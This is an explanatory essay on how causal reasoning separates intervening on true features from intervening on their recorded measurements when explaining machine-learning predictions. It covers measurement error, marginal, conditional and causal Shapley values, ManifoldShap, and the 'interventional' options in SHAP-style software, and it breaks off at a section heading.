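# Explaining a Prediction Causally: Intervening on Features or on Their Measurements

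## The predictor, its inputs and what they measure

A machine-learning predictor is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Its inputs are recorded values, such as the entries in a loan file or a medical chart, and its output is an estimate of something nobody has observed yet, such as whether an applicant will repay. Many predictors have too many parameters for a person to follow the calculation, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that report how much each input mattered to an output. Many of these methods explain a prediction by reporting what it would have been if one variable had taken a different value.

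Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance of repayment from an applicant's recorded income and other inputs. The lender rejects an applicant whose recorded income is 30,000 and explains that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000. This could mean changing the record to 40,000 while her pay stays the same, or it could mean that she finds a better-paid job. A better-paid job would eventually change the record too, and probably also her savings and overdraft, which the model may also use. The two changes often lead to different predictions.

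Ordinary language uses the same words for a feature and its measurement, so the ambiguity is easy to miss. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a typical explanation of a stroke prediction: if the patient's body-mass index had been 27 instead of 33, the prediction would have been 0 instead of 1. This could mean changing the number in her chart, which takes a second, or changing her actual body-mass index, which would take months and probably change her blood pressure too.

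### Observing a value and setting it

To keep the two readings apart, we need a notation for changing one thing while leaving another alone. The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each express one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, starts with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y. The disease has the equation x = u, where u stands for its unexplained causes, and the symptom has the equation y = βx + w, where w stands for whatever else affects the symptom. The second equation can be rearranged as x = (y − w)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. To specify the causal direction, the model treats each equation as an assignment from right to left, and a diagram shows this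 as an arrow from cause to effect.

Data alone cannot determine the direction of causation. As Pearl points out, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases contains no information about whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

A do-intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into X and keeps every arrow out of it. In Pearl's small model of a disease x and its symptom y, do(y = 0) suppresses the symptom and leaves the disease at u, while do(x = 0) removes the disease and lets the symptom fall to w. The operation makes sense only if the equations are autonomous, meaning that one mechanism can change without disturbing the rest. Autonomy is an assumption about the world that a modeller has to defend case by case.

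The barometer is the standard example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, atmospheric pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the reading has no effect on the storm. In an invented example, pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer shows the right level nine times in ten, and storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. If someone observes a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%. If someone pushes the needle down, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%, which is the rate across all days.

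This holds only if the experimenter pushes the needle independently of the pressure. If she first checked the pressure and then set the dial to match, she would preserve the correlation, so in the encyclopedia's version she consults a randomizing device. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces her with a dog that can press a button to raise the reading. Pressing the button removes the arrows into the reading, which makes the reading useless as an indicator of pressure.

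A forecaster who looks only at the dial gives a 55% chance of a storm when the reading is low and 15% when it is high. Pushing the needle down moves the forecast to 55% but leaves the chance of a storm at 35%. If someone could lower the pressure itself, the chance of a storm would rise to 60%, and the forecast would average 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 15 = 51%, because one reading in ten would still be wrong. The lender's model is in the forecaster's position because its inputs are all measurements.

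### Records as measurements with error

X denotes a true feature of a person or object, such as real income, and M denotes its measurement, the recorded value that goes into the predictor. The measurement error E is the difference between them, so M = X + E. This can be read causally as another structural equation, in which real income causes recorded income and E represents the other causes, such as a typing slip, a bonus entered twice, or a payslip from an unusual month.

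Statisticians call the error classical when it averages zero and is independent of the true feature. The calculations here also assume it is independent of the target Y (the real-world quantity the lender wants to predict) and of the errors in other measurements. Real records can violate all of these assumptions. For example, if people with low incomes overstate them and people with high incomes understate them, the error E depends on the true income X, and the formulas below need changing.

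The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true feature:

reliability = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(E))

A perfect record has reliability 1, and a record of pure noise has reliability 0.

Error of this kind changes what a predictor learns. Suppose that Y = βX + noise, and that an analyst who has only the records fits a straight line of Y on M. The least-squares slope is Cov(M, Y) / Var(M). Since E is independent of Y, it adds nothing to the numerator but adds Var(E) to the denominator, so the slope is β times the reliability. If the true slope is 1 and the feature and error have equal variances, the reliability and the fitted slope are both 0.5. This shrinkage is called attenuation. Extra noise in Y makes the estimated slope less precise but does not pull it towards zero.

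Whether attenuation is a fault depends on the purpose. A slope of 0.5 is wrong for an economist who wants to know the effect of income on repayment, but right for a lender predicting repayment from recorded income. When half of the variation in the records is error, the best linear estimate for an applicant whose recorded income is 10,000 above average is that they earn about 5,000 above average, so a slope of 1 would give the record too much weight. More data will not remove the attenuation, because the fitted line is already the best linear prediction from noisy records. A predictor can therefore be as good as its inputs allow and still have weights that differ from the effects of the true features.

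### The prediction as a variable of its own

Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017) showed in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* why a causal analysis has to keep the prediction f(M) separate from the target Y, even though training aims to bring the two close together. They started with the causal graph of the data, which includes the target as one of its variables, and added a new node for the prediction. Every input to the predictor has an arrow into that node, and in a linear model the strength of the arrow is the input's fitted weight.

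The new node is necessary because different mechanisms produce the target and the prediction. An effect is often excellent evidence of its cause, so a good predictor uses the target's effects as well as its causes. For example, infection causes fever, but in a model that predicts infection from temperature, the arrow runs from temperature to prediction. Holding the thermometer against a lamp raises only the measured temperature, while an hour in a sauna raises the patient's actual temperature. Both raise the predicted chance of infection without causing an infection.

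Blöbaum and Shimizu make the general point that if the target has no causes among the variables in the graph, interventions on the inputs can change the prediction but not the target. One of their examples is a model that predicts the number of cylinders in a car's engine from the car's other properties. An engineer could alter those properties until the model predicted four cylinders instead of six, but the engine would still have six.

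Their practical aim was to find how much a feature must change to reach a desired prediction. The naive method solves the prediction formula for one input and holds the others fixed. But a real change in a feature also alters the features downstream of it, so the prediction misses the goal. In their opening example, a higher dose of a medicine may raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure, which the classifier also uses. Their method passes the change through the causal graph and then through the predictor.

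The researchers compared the naive values with those computed through the graph on 1,000 randomly generated linear systems, most with about 70 variables. Half of the cases belonged to the desired class before any intervention. The naive values brought only about 68% of new cases into that class, even when the researchers aimed for a very confident prediction. With the values computed through the graph, the share kept rising as they aimed for more confident predictions. The researchers had the true graph in these simulations, which is a considerable advantage.

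On a dataset of some 400 cars, they had to estimate the graph from the data. Their method recommended eight, six or four cylinders to achieve a fuel economy of 15, 21 or 30 miles per gallon respectively, whereas the naive formula produced negative or absurdly large numbers of cylinders. Nobody tested the recommendations on real engines, so the only evidence for them here is that they look sensible.

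Blöbaum and Shimizu assumed that the predictor receives the features themselves. Allowing for error means splitting each feature into two nodes, the true feature and its measurement, a separation that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also make, though in their setting the two normally have equal values. The full graph then looks like this:

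- True features X may cause one another, and may be causes or effects of the target Y.
- Each measurement M has two causes, its true feature and its error E.
- The prediction f(M) has the measurements as its only causes.
- No arrow leads from a measurement or a prediction back to X or Y.

The last item is a simplification. A refused loan can damage a person's later income, and a graph covering several years would need an arrow for that effect. The simpler graph is enough for a single prediction at one moment.

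The two readings of the lender's explanation correspond to two interventions. A measurement intervention, do(M = m), sets the recorded value to m, regardless of the true feature and the measurement error. A feature intervention, do(X = x), sets the true feature to x. The recorded value still depends on both the feature and the error, so it reflects the new feature value with the same error as before.

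Measurement error can also make an intervention change the prediction and the target by different amounts, even when the predictor uses the right variables. In Blöbaum and Shimizu's setting, the two effects match when the inputs are exactly the target's direct causes. In the example with one cause, a true slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, the predictor uses only a measurement of that cause. Raising the true feature by one unit raises the target by 1 but the prediction by only 0.5.

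### Three questions about one variable

Asking how much income matters to the lender's model can therefore mean any of the following:

- How does f(M) respond to do(M = m), a different entry in the file?
- How does f(M) respond to do(X = x), a different income in reality?
- How does Y respond to do(X = x), or in other words, does a higher income make the applicant more likely to repay?

A constructed example with two features gives three different answers. Let true income have variance 1. Let savings equal income plus independent variation, also of variance 1, so that each extra unit of income adds a unit of savings. Repayment (treated here as a numerical score) equals income plus noise, and savings have no effect on it. The file contains the exact value of savings, but its value for income has an error of variance 1, which gives a reliability of 0.5. A least-squares fit of repayment to the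 two recorded values gives each a weight of 1/3. The effects of raising each variable by one unit are as follows.

| Variable | Record changed: effect on f(M) | True feature changed: effect on f(M) | True feature changed: effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Savings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Income and savings affect the prediction equally when their recorded values are changed, but income has twice the effect of savings when the true values are changed, because a real rise in income affects the prediction through both recorded income and savings. Only income affects repayment itself. The model gives weight to savings because they carry information about income that is missing from the noisy income record.

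The error causes all of these differences. If the file contained income exactly, least squares would give income a weight of 1 and savings a weight of 0, and the three numbers in each row of the table would be equal. Causal links between the features can make the columns differ even without error, as in Blöbaum and Shimizu's examples, but here they do so only because the error leads least squares to give savings some weight.

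Freiesleben divides "importance" along related lines. He separates explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it models, and associations from causal effects, which gives four possible subjects for an explanation. The two causal ones are how intervening on an input variable affects the prediction and how it affects the target. He ties effects on the prediction to robustness and effects on the target to recourse, which is advice to people on what to change to get a better decision. His scheme does not distinguish a feature from its record, so it does not separate the first two questions above.

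Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several senses in which a feature can have no importance, and show that they are not equivalent. A feature may be irrelevant because the function f does not depend on it, because it is statistically independent of the target, because it adds no information to the other features, because leaving it out does not reduce accuracy, or because intervening on it does not change the target. For example, if Y = 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise, either coin alone is independent of Y, but the two together determine it. Each coin is therefore irrelevant in the second sense but relevant in the third.

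The senses agree under special conditions. For example, if an experimenter assigns a feature at random, the feature is statistically independent of the target if and only if it has no causal effect on the target. Raskutti and colleagues argue that, outside such conditions, researchers should not benchmark two importance methods against each other unless both measure importance in the same sense. Recorded savings in the table show why. They are relevant by two of the tests, because the function depends on them and they improve its accuracy, but real savings have no effect on repayment.

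Most of this scheme concerns a feature's effect on the target, but Raskutti and colleagues include a case of the middle question when they discuss fairness. Under their definition, counterfactual fairness requires that an intervention do(X = x) on a protected attribute such as sex not change the distribution of the prediction f(M). Changing the entry for sex in the file would not test this, because a model can pick up the attribute's effects through other inputs.

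### Sharing a prediction among its inputs

The three questions concern one variable at a time, but explaining a single decision usually requires giving each input a share of the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. When inputs interact or depend on one another, an input's share can depend on the order in which one considers them. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's share over all orders.

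It starts from a value function v(T), which gives the worth of the prediction when only the inputs in the set T are fixed at the applicant's values. Here that worth is the expected prediction under those conditions, minus the overall average. Fixing input i as well adds v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|))

where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out i, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose that many from the other n − 1. The values of all inputs add up exactly to the gap. With two inputs there are only two orders, each with weight one half:

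φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Janzing and colleagues work through an example that fits a loan file well. Two entries are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and half of the applicants have 1 in both. The prediction is the first entry, f(m₁, m₂) = m₁, so the average prediction is ½. An applicant with 1 in both entries has a prediction of 1, which is ½ above the average, and this difference has to be divided between the two entries.

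The formula does not specify how to treat the inputs that are not fixed yet. A marginal expectation averages them over their usual distribution. Fixing the second entry at 1 then leaves the average of the first at ½, so v({2}) = 0, while v({1}) and v({1, 2}) are both ½. The first entry gets ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and the second gets 0.

A conditional expectation averages the unfixed inputs over the cases that share the fixed values. Everyone with 1 in the second entry also has 1 in the first, so v({2}) rises to ½. The first entry now gets ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, and the second also gets ¼, even though f doesn't use it. Fixing the true features by a do-intervention gives another value function, which leads to causal Shapley values.

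## Changing the recorded value

Anyone with access to a predictor can see how its prediction responds to a different recorded value by entering that value and running the predictor again. A Shapley calculation is harder because it fixes only some of the inputs, and the predictor needs values for all of them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the SHAP software in 2017, proposed averaging over the remaining inputs with a conditional expectation. Since this is difficult to compute, their software used a marginal expectation instead, which they justified by assuming that the inputs are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve on this approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectation was already the right quantity.

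### Cutting the arrow into the record

Let T be the set of inputs to fix, m_T the values to fix them at, and R the remaining inputs.

1. Start from the causal graph in which each true feature X and its measurement M are separate nodes.
2. Apply do(M_T = m_T), which removes the arrows into the chosen measurements.
3. Note that the only arrow out of a measurement leads to the prediction. Setting some records therefore cannot change the true features, the errors or the other records, so the records in R keep their usual joint distribution.
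4. Apply f to the fixed values together with the records in R, and average:

E[f(M) | do(M_T = m_T)] = E[f(m_T, M_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. To estimate it for the applicant with a recorded income of 30,000, an analyst keeps that entry, copies all the other entries from a past applicant's file, and runs the predictor. The analyst repeats this with a few hundred files and averages the results.

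Copying the entries from the same file preserves the correlations among them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each unfixed input separately. The two methods can give different results. If a predictor multiplies two 0/1 entries that always agree and are 1 half the time, the average product is ½ when the analyst copies them together and ¼ when she draws them separately.

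The true features do not appear on the right-hand side, so the analyst doesn't need to know whether income causes savings, whether something else causes both, or whether either affects repayment. The only causal claim is that a program's inputs cause its output, a remark Janzing and colleagues call trivial but necessary. Causal Shapley values, which intervene on the true features, do require such causal knowledge.

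The derivation also holds with measurement error, because errors are further causes of the records and the intervention cuts those arrows too. The errors may even be correlated. Suppose a clerk sometimes opens the wrong applicant's folder and copies both income and savings from it. A surprisingly high recorded income then suggests that the savings entry is too high as well, but typing a higher income into the file by hand does not change the savings entry. Janzing and colleagues treat the same structure without measurement error, with a hidden common cause behind three inputs. The effect of setting the first input is an average over the usual joint distribution of the other two, which can be computed without observing the hidden cause.

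### Crediting an entry that the predictor does not use

In Janzing and colleagues' example, the two entries are always equal and f(m₁, m₂) = m₁. The example also covers applicants with 0 in both entries. The values below are differences from the average prediction of ½.

| Inputs fixed | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | m₁ − ½ | m₁ − ½ |
| Second | m₁ − ½ | 0 |
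| Both | m₁ − ½ | m₁ − ½ |

Under conditional expectations, the second entry contributes m₁ − ½ when it comes first in the order and nothing when it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore

φ₂ = ½ (m₁ − ½) + ½ · 0 = m₁/2 − ¼

which is ¼ for an applicant with ones and −¼ for an applicant with zeros. It is never 0, although changing the second entry never changes the prediction. Under marginal expectations the second entry contributes nothing in either order, so φ₂ = 0 for everyone.

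This does not violate the Shapley axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the predictor f. Conditional averaging produces a v that depends on the second entry even when f does not, and the Shapley formula then divides up v correctly.

Measurement error weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose typing errors make the two entries disagree in one file in ten, while each is still 1 half the time. For an applicant with two ones, conditioning on the second entry now raises the expected first entry from 0.5 to 0.9. The conditional shares of the first and second entries become 0.3 and 0.2, while the marginal shares stay at 0.5 and 0. An unused record's conditional share thus depends on how closely the record tracks one that the predictor uses.

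The lender's model with equal weights of 1/3 on recorded income and savings shows that the two averages can also disagree about an input the predictor does use. For any linear predictor, fixing an input at its recorded value changes the marginal expectation by the same amount in every order, so the marginal Shapley value is just the weight times the distance from the average:

φⱼ = αⱼ (mⱼ − E[Mⱼ])

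Suppose an applicant's recorded income is 3 units above average and her savings are exactly average. The marginal shares are 1 for income and 0 for savings. If the records follow a normal distribution, the conditional shares are 1.25 and −0.25. Savings get a negative share because people with her recorded income have, on average, savings 1.5 units above the mean, and hers are lower. Both sets of shares are true of her file, but only the marginal shares describe how the entries affect the prediction.

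Janzing and colleagues compared their experimental results with the linear formula. They simulated normally distributed data, first with three inputs and one weight set to zero, then with ten inputs and three weights set to zero. They drew the other weights at random and repeated this 1,000 times. They also used a public smartphone dataset with 561 variables and 10,299 cases. In each of another 1,000 runs, they picked four variables at random and fitted a linear model that predicts one of them from the other three. They conclude that marginal expectations come closer to the formula's values, and in the simulations the results are most precise for inputs with zero weight. They show the errors only as histograms, without summary statistics.

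These experiments add little to the argument. The benchmark is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so estimates based on marginal expectations could differ from it only through sampling error. Someone who prefers conditional expectations would reject the benchmark, and more runs would not settle that disagreement. The experiments do show that the choice between marginal and conditional expectations makes a visible difference on ordinary correlated data.

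Another complaint applies to both kinds of average. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi had pointed out that two inputs can get different shares even when the predictor treats them alike. Suppose the predictor adds two independent inputs that are each 1 or 2, where the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. If both are 2, the first gets 0.1 and the second 0.5. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since the value farther from its average does more to explain why the prediction is unusual. That seems right for a method meant to explain a departure from the average.

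There is a real case for conditional expectations. Kumar and colleagues trace it to the idea that an input's information content depends on how well the other inputs predict it. In redlining, a lender discriminates through the applicant's neighbourhood. A model may not use a recorded race column but may use the neighbourhood, which race helps to predict. Conditional expectations then give race a share of the attribution, while marginal expectations give it none. An auditor looking for proxies may well want the conditional attribution.

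However, the size of a conditional share is hard to interpret because it depends on which columns the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a third column identical to the two equal entries, the three get 1/6 each, where the two had 1/4 each, although the predictor has not changed. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a sensitive feature and a perfectly correlated substitute. Two fairness audits of effectively the same function would produce different numbers if only one counted the substitute as a separate input.

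### Inputs computed from other inputs

The derivation assumed that no arrow runs from one record to another. Many systems violate this assumption because they compute some of the predictor's inputs from others. For example, body-mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so an arrow runs from recorded height to the index.

Suppose a clinic's model uses an invented risk score, 2 × index + 10 × height in metres. A patient weighs 81 kg and is 1.80 m tall, but a nurse types 1.50. The system computes an index of 36 and a score of 87. Three different changes could count as correcting the height or its consequences:

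| Change | Height input | Index input | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 36 | 87 | |
| Correct the recorded height, then recompute | 1.80 | 25 | 68 | −19 |
| Change only the predictor's height input | 1.80 | 36 | 90 | +3 |
| Change only the predictor's index input | 1.50 | 25 | 65 | −22 |

Correcting the record lowers the score by 19, while changing the height as it enters the predictor raises it by 3. All three interventions change data without changing the patient's body, but they cut the graph in different places.

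The marginal formula is still correct for an intervention on the predictor's own inputs, because changing them there affects only the prediction. But a patient who asks what would happen if the clinic corrected her recorded height is asking about an earlier intervention, before the index is computed. The simplest remedy is to treat the computation of the index as part of the predictor. The analyst defines a new function that computes the index from recorded height and recorded weight, then computes the score, and applies the marginal formula to that function. The index then no longer has a share of its own, which may disappoint a clinician who thinks in terms of the index. The analyst must also have both the trained model and the code that prepares its inputs.

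In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) instead recommend reporting marginal shares by default for tree-based models on tabular data, and discussing conditional shares when two columns are functionally related. Conditional averaging keeps the index consistent with the height, but it also changes the expected weight, because patients with a recorded height of 1.80 m weigh more on average than patients recorded at 1.50 m. Correcting a typing error in the height does not change the measured weight. For computed inputs, moving the cut looks like the better solution.

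### Combinations that never occur

Moving the cut ensures that computed inputs match their sources, but it does not help with inputs that are merely correlated. If an analyst fixes the recorded age at 19 and copies the remaining entries from past files, some of the resulting applicants will be 19 years old with thirty years in their current job. The training data contained no such cases, so the predictor's output for them may be arbitrary.

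Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal expectations a catch-22. Conditional expectations avoid strange combinations of inputs, but an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, and the shares depend on which columns count as inputs. Marginal expectations are easy to compute, but they make the explanation depend on how the predictor extrapolates. In one of their examples, a model has two independent inputs and a third that is their product. If the analyst fixes the first two and draws the third from other cases, the third is almost never the product of the first two.

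Three predictors, which return the first entry, the second entry, and the product of the two, give the same output on real files, where the two entries are equal. No accuracy test on such files can tell them apart, but their marginal shares differ. For an applicant with two ones, the shares are ½ and 0 for the first predictor, 0 and ½ for the second, and ¼ and ¼ for the third.

Someone can exploit this to hide discrimination. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but applies a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. The explanation software mostly queries the model with artificial inputs, so the explanation describes the harmless rule even though the model still discriminates against real people.

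How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who edits one entry of a file can create a combination that past files lack, and it is then useful to know how the predictor responds. The three predictors above would respond differently to a single altered entry. Measurement error also makes some odd combinations less unusual than they seem, because two properties that always agree in reality will sometimes disagree in the records, and the predictor may have trained on such files.

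This defence works better for single edits than for Shapley values. With twenty inputs, a typical step of the calculation takes about half of the entries from the applicant and half from someone else, and nobody is going to submit such a file. The average still describes the function f correctly, but much of it may concern behaviour that will never affect anyone.

### Keeping the intervention within realistic data

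Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a compromise. (Blöbaum and Minorics had also worked on the original argument with Janzing.) Their method, ManifoldShap, keeps the intervention but discards the unrealistic combinations that it creates. Let Z be a region of input space that contains the realistic cases. The worth of the prediction with the inputs in T fixed, before subtracting the baseline, is

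E[f(M) | do(M_T = m_T), M ∈ Z]

To calculate it, they write it as a ratio:

E[f(M) · 1(M ∈ Z) | do(M_T = m_T)] / P(M ∈ Z | do(M_T = m_T))

where 1(M ∈ Z) equals 1 for a combination inside the region and 0 outside. When the cut is at the predictor's inputs, both parts of the ratio are marginal expectations. The analyst pastes the fixed values into past files as before, throws out the results that fall outside Z, and averages the predictions for the rest. The shares then add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction within Z.

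The analyst has to choose Z. It can be the region where the data density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of cases. It can also come from a classifier trained to tell real cases from altered ones.

The main theoretical result is that if two predictors differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most δ, however much the predictors disagree outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove that neither marginal nor conditional expectations have such a bound. They also prove that, among value functions that average f over some distribution and are robust in this sense, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

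They first tested the method on two simulated inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a predictor that equals the first input. They then added five times the second input to the predictor outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. They computed shares for 500 cases and counted how often each method ranked the second input above the first. On realistic data the predictor does not use the second input, so the ideal count is zero.

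| Method | Original predictor | Altered predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, unrestricted | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The method based on conditional expectations ranked the second input as most important in more than 30% of cases, even with the original predictor. ManifoldShap made a few mistakes that the unrestricted method avoided, but it was much more robust to the alteration of the predictor.

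For a more realistic test, Taufiq and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' attack using two datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the other dataset contains crime statistics for communities in the United States. They built classifiers that used only race on realistic inputs and only two made-up columns, both correlated with race, on all other inputs. In the crime dataset, race was measured as the white percentage of a community's population. Under both marginal and conditional expectations, a made-up column was the top input more often than race was. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a made-up column first.

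This is good evidence that the restriction works when the analyst knows where to draw the boundary. But in these tests, the researchers had altered the classifier outside the same region, Z, that ManifoldShap used. An analyst facing a hostile developer would have to guess the boundary. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method protects only against changes outside Z and that a poor choice of Z undermines it.

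They also acknowledge that the restriction makes the shares less accurate as causal effects, especially when realistic cases occupy only a thin part of the input space. The two equal entries are an extreme case. If Z contains only the files in which the entries agree, fixing the second entry at 1 forces the first to be 1. ManifoldShap then gives each entry ¼, as conditional expectations do, and again credits an entry that the predictor does not use. If typing errors make the entries disagree in one file in ten and Z includes those files too, the shares return to ½ and 0. So the unused entry's share can depend entirely on how rare a combination must be for the analyst to call it unrealistic. An unused input is sure to get zero only if its value does not affect whether a case falls inside Z.

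Taufiq and colleagues suggest that such credit could be defended because a predictor equal to zero outside Z would depend on the second entry, yet be indistinguishable from f on realistic data. This defence requires giving up on saying which of several functions, all equivalent on such data, the computer is running. An analyst who only wants to describe behaviour on realistic data may accept that, but one who wants to know the effect of editing an entry cannot.

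### What "interventional" means in software

Sarpong and Commey count the choice of average among five specifications behind any method of this kind, and say it decides what a feature's absence means. They list a "marginal (interventional)" value function and a conditional one, and note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. They conclude that an analyst who reports a Shapley value without naming the value function has left the quantity undefined.

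They are less reliable on causal questions. They write that Janzing and colleagues' causal interpretation depends on the user having specified the correct causal graph. Claims about income and savings in the world would require that, but the derivation for recorded values does not.

Software labels encourage the opposite mistake. SHAP's explainer for tree-based models has an "interventional" option that computes the marginal expectation, so it measures the effect on the prediction of changing a record. The user supplies a background dataset, typically 100 to 1,000 past cases, but no causal graph, so the option does not account for income raising savings. A reader could easily conclude that it does, because the documentation states that the option handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", citing Janzing and colleagues.

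Two other libraries use "interventional" in the same way. shapiq fills in the unfixed inputs from a background dataset, and Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* describes the method as making the fixed and missing inputs independent.

Users may not notice which average they are getting. Since version 0.47, SHAP's tree explainer has used the interventional option by default if the user provides background data. Without it, the explainer follows the trees' branches and weights each one by the number of training cases that went down it, which approximates a conditional expectation. Two analysts using default settings can therefore get different shares for the same prediction if only one of them supplies background data.

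Neither setting shows what would happen if someone changed the world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which is part of SHAP's documentation. They simulated a company whose model predicts whether customers will renew a subscription. Customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions, because people who need the product use it more and are more likely to report its bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal slightly less likely. Adding fictitious bug reports to a customer's record would tend to raise the prediction without changing the customer's chance of renewing.

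## Changing the true feature

Suppose the rejected applicant finds a job that pays 40,000. Her savings will probably grow too, and the lender will receive new records of her income and savings, with the usual errors. To find out what the model will then predict, an analyst has to work out how her circumstances change and what the new records will contain, then run the model on those records.

Let T be the set of true features that someone changes, and R the other true features. Under do(X_T = x_T), any feature in R that depends on those in T responds, and the others keep their usual distribution. The measurement process then turns true values into records, with probabilities P(m | x_T, x_R) that include the errors. Averaging the prediction over both steps gives

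E[f(M) | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ Σ f(m) · P(m | x_T, x_R) · P(x_R | do(X_T = x_T))

where the sums run over all values of x_R and m (for continuous variables they become integrals). An analyst with a causal model can estimate this by simulation. She sets the features in T, draws the others from the causal graph, adds a random error to each record, runs the predictor, and averages over many draws. The applicant's own error may well stay the same when her income changes, but the analyst doesn't know it, so she averages over the errors that such files usually contain.

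Unlike editing the file, this calculation includes the change's effects on other features and averages the predictor's response over measurement error. Only the first difference affects the lender's model with weights of 1/3 on recorded income and savings, because the model is linear and the errors average out. A unit of real income raised its prediction by 2/3, compared with 1/3 for a unit in the file, because real income also affects savings.

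### How error blurs the response

Measurement errors do not average out in a model with a threshold. Suppose a predictor reads one recorded value and returns 1 (approve) if the value is above 0, and 0 (reject) otherwise. If someone edits the recorded value upward, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 as the value passes 0.

If someone sets the true feature to x instead, the record becomes x + E, and the predictor approves whenever E is greater than −x. For a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average prediction is

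E[f(M) | do(X = x)] = Φ(x/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The jump has become a smooth curve. With σ = 1, the two interventions compare as follows.

| Value set | Record set: prediction | True feature set: average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 |

Moving the record from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the prediction by 1, but moving the true feature from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it by only 0.38 on average. At higher values, changing the true feature can have the larger effect. Moving the record from 1 to 2 changes nothing, because both values lead to approval, while moving the true feature from 1 to 2 raises the prediction by 0.14 on average. An applicant whose real income is a little above the limit still gains from a pay rise, because it makes a rejection caused by a faulty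 record less likely.

How much this matters depends on the size of the error. With σ = 0.1, a true value of 0.5 lies five standard deviations above the threshold, and the average prediction is practically 1.

### Causal Shapley values

The same intervention can serve as the value function for a Shapley calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the worth of a set T as

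v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]

and divide the prediction among the features in the usual way. They call the results causal Shapley values because other researchers were already using "interventional" for the marginal kind. They write f(X), where the formula above has f(M), because they chose not to distinguish features in the real world from the inputs of the model. Their value function is therefore the error-free case, in which every record equals its true feature.

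They also split each contribution in two. Suppose the features in T are already fixed, and the analyst now fixes feature i as well. She first puts the value xᵢ into the predictor and leaves the distribution of the unfixed features as it was. The change in the average prediction is the direct effect:

direct = E[f(x_T, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_T = x_T)] − E[f(x_T, Xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_T = x_T)]

She then lets the unfixed features respond to the new value, and the further change is the indirect effect:

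indirect = E[f(x_T, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_T = x_T, Xᵢ = xᵢ)] − E[f(x_T, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_T = x_T)]

Here R is the set of features that are still not fixed after i has been fixed. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part, because fixing one input never changes the distribution of the others.

Suppose both records are correct for the earlier applicant, whose income is 3 units above average and whose savings are exactly average. If the analyst fixes income first, it contributes 1 directly and 1 through savings. If the analyst fixes savings first, income can no longer act through them and contributes only 1. Income's causal Shapley value is therefore 1.5. Savings contribute 0 when fixed first and −1 when fixed second, because a person with that income would normally have saved more, so the value for savings is −0.5. For the same applicant, the marginal shares were 1 and 0, and the conditional shares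 were 1.25 and −0.25.

### One predictor, four causal graphs

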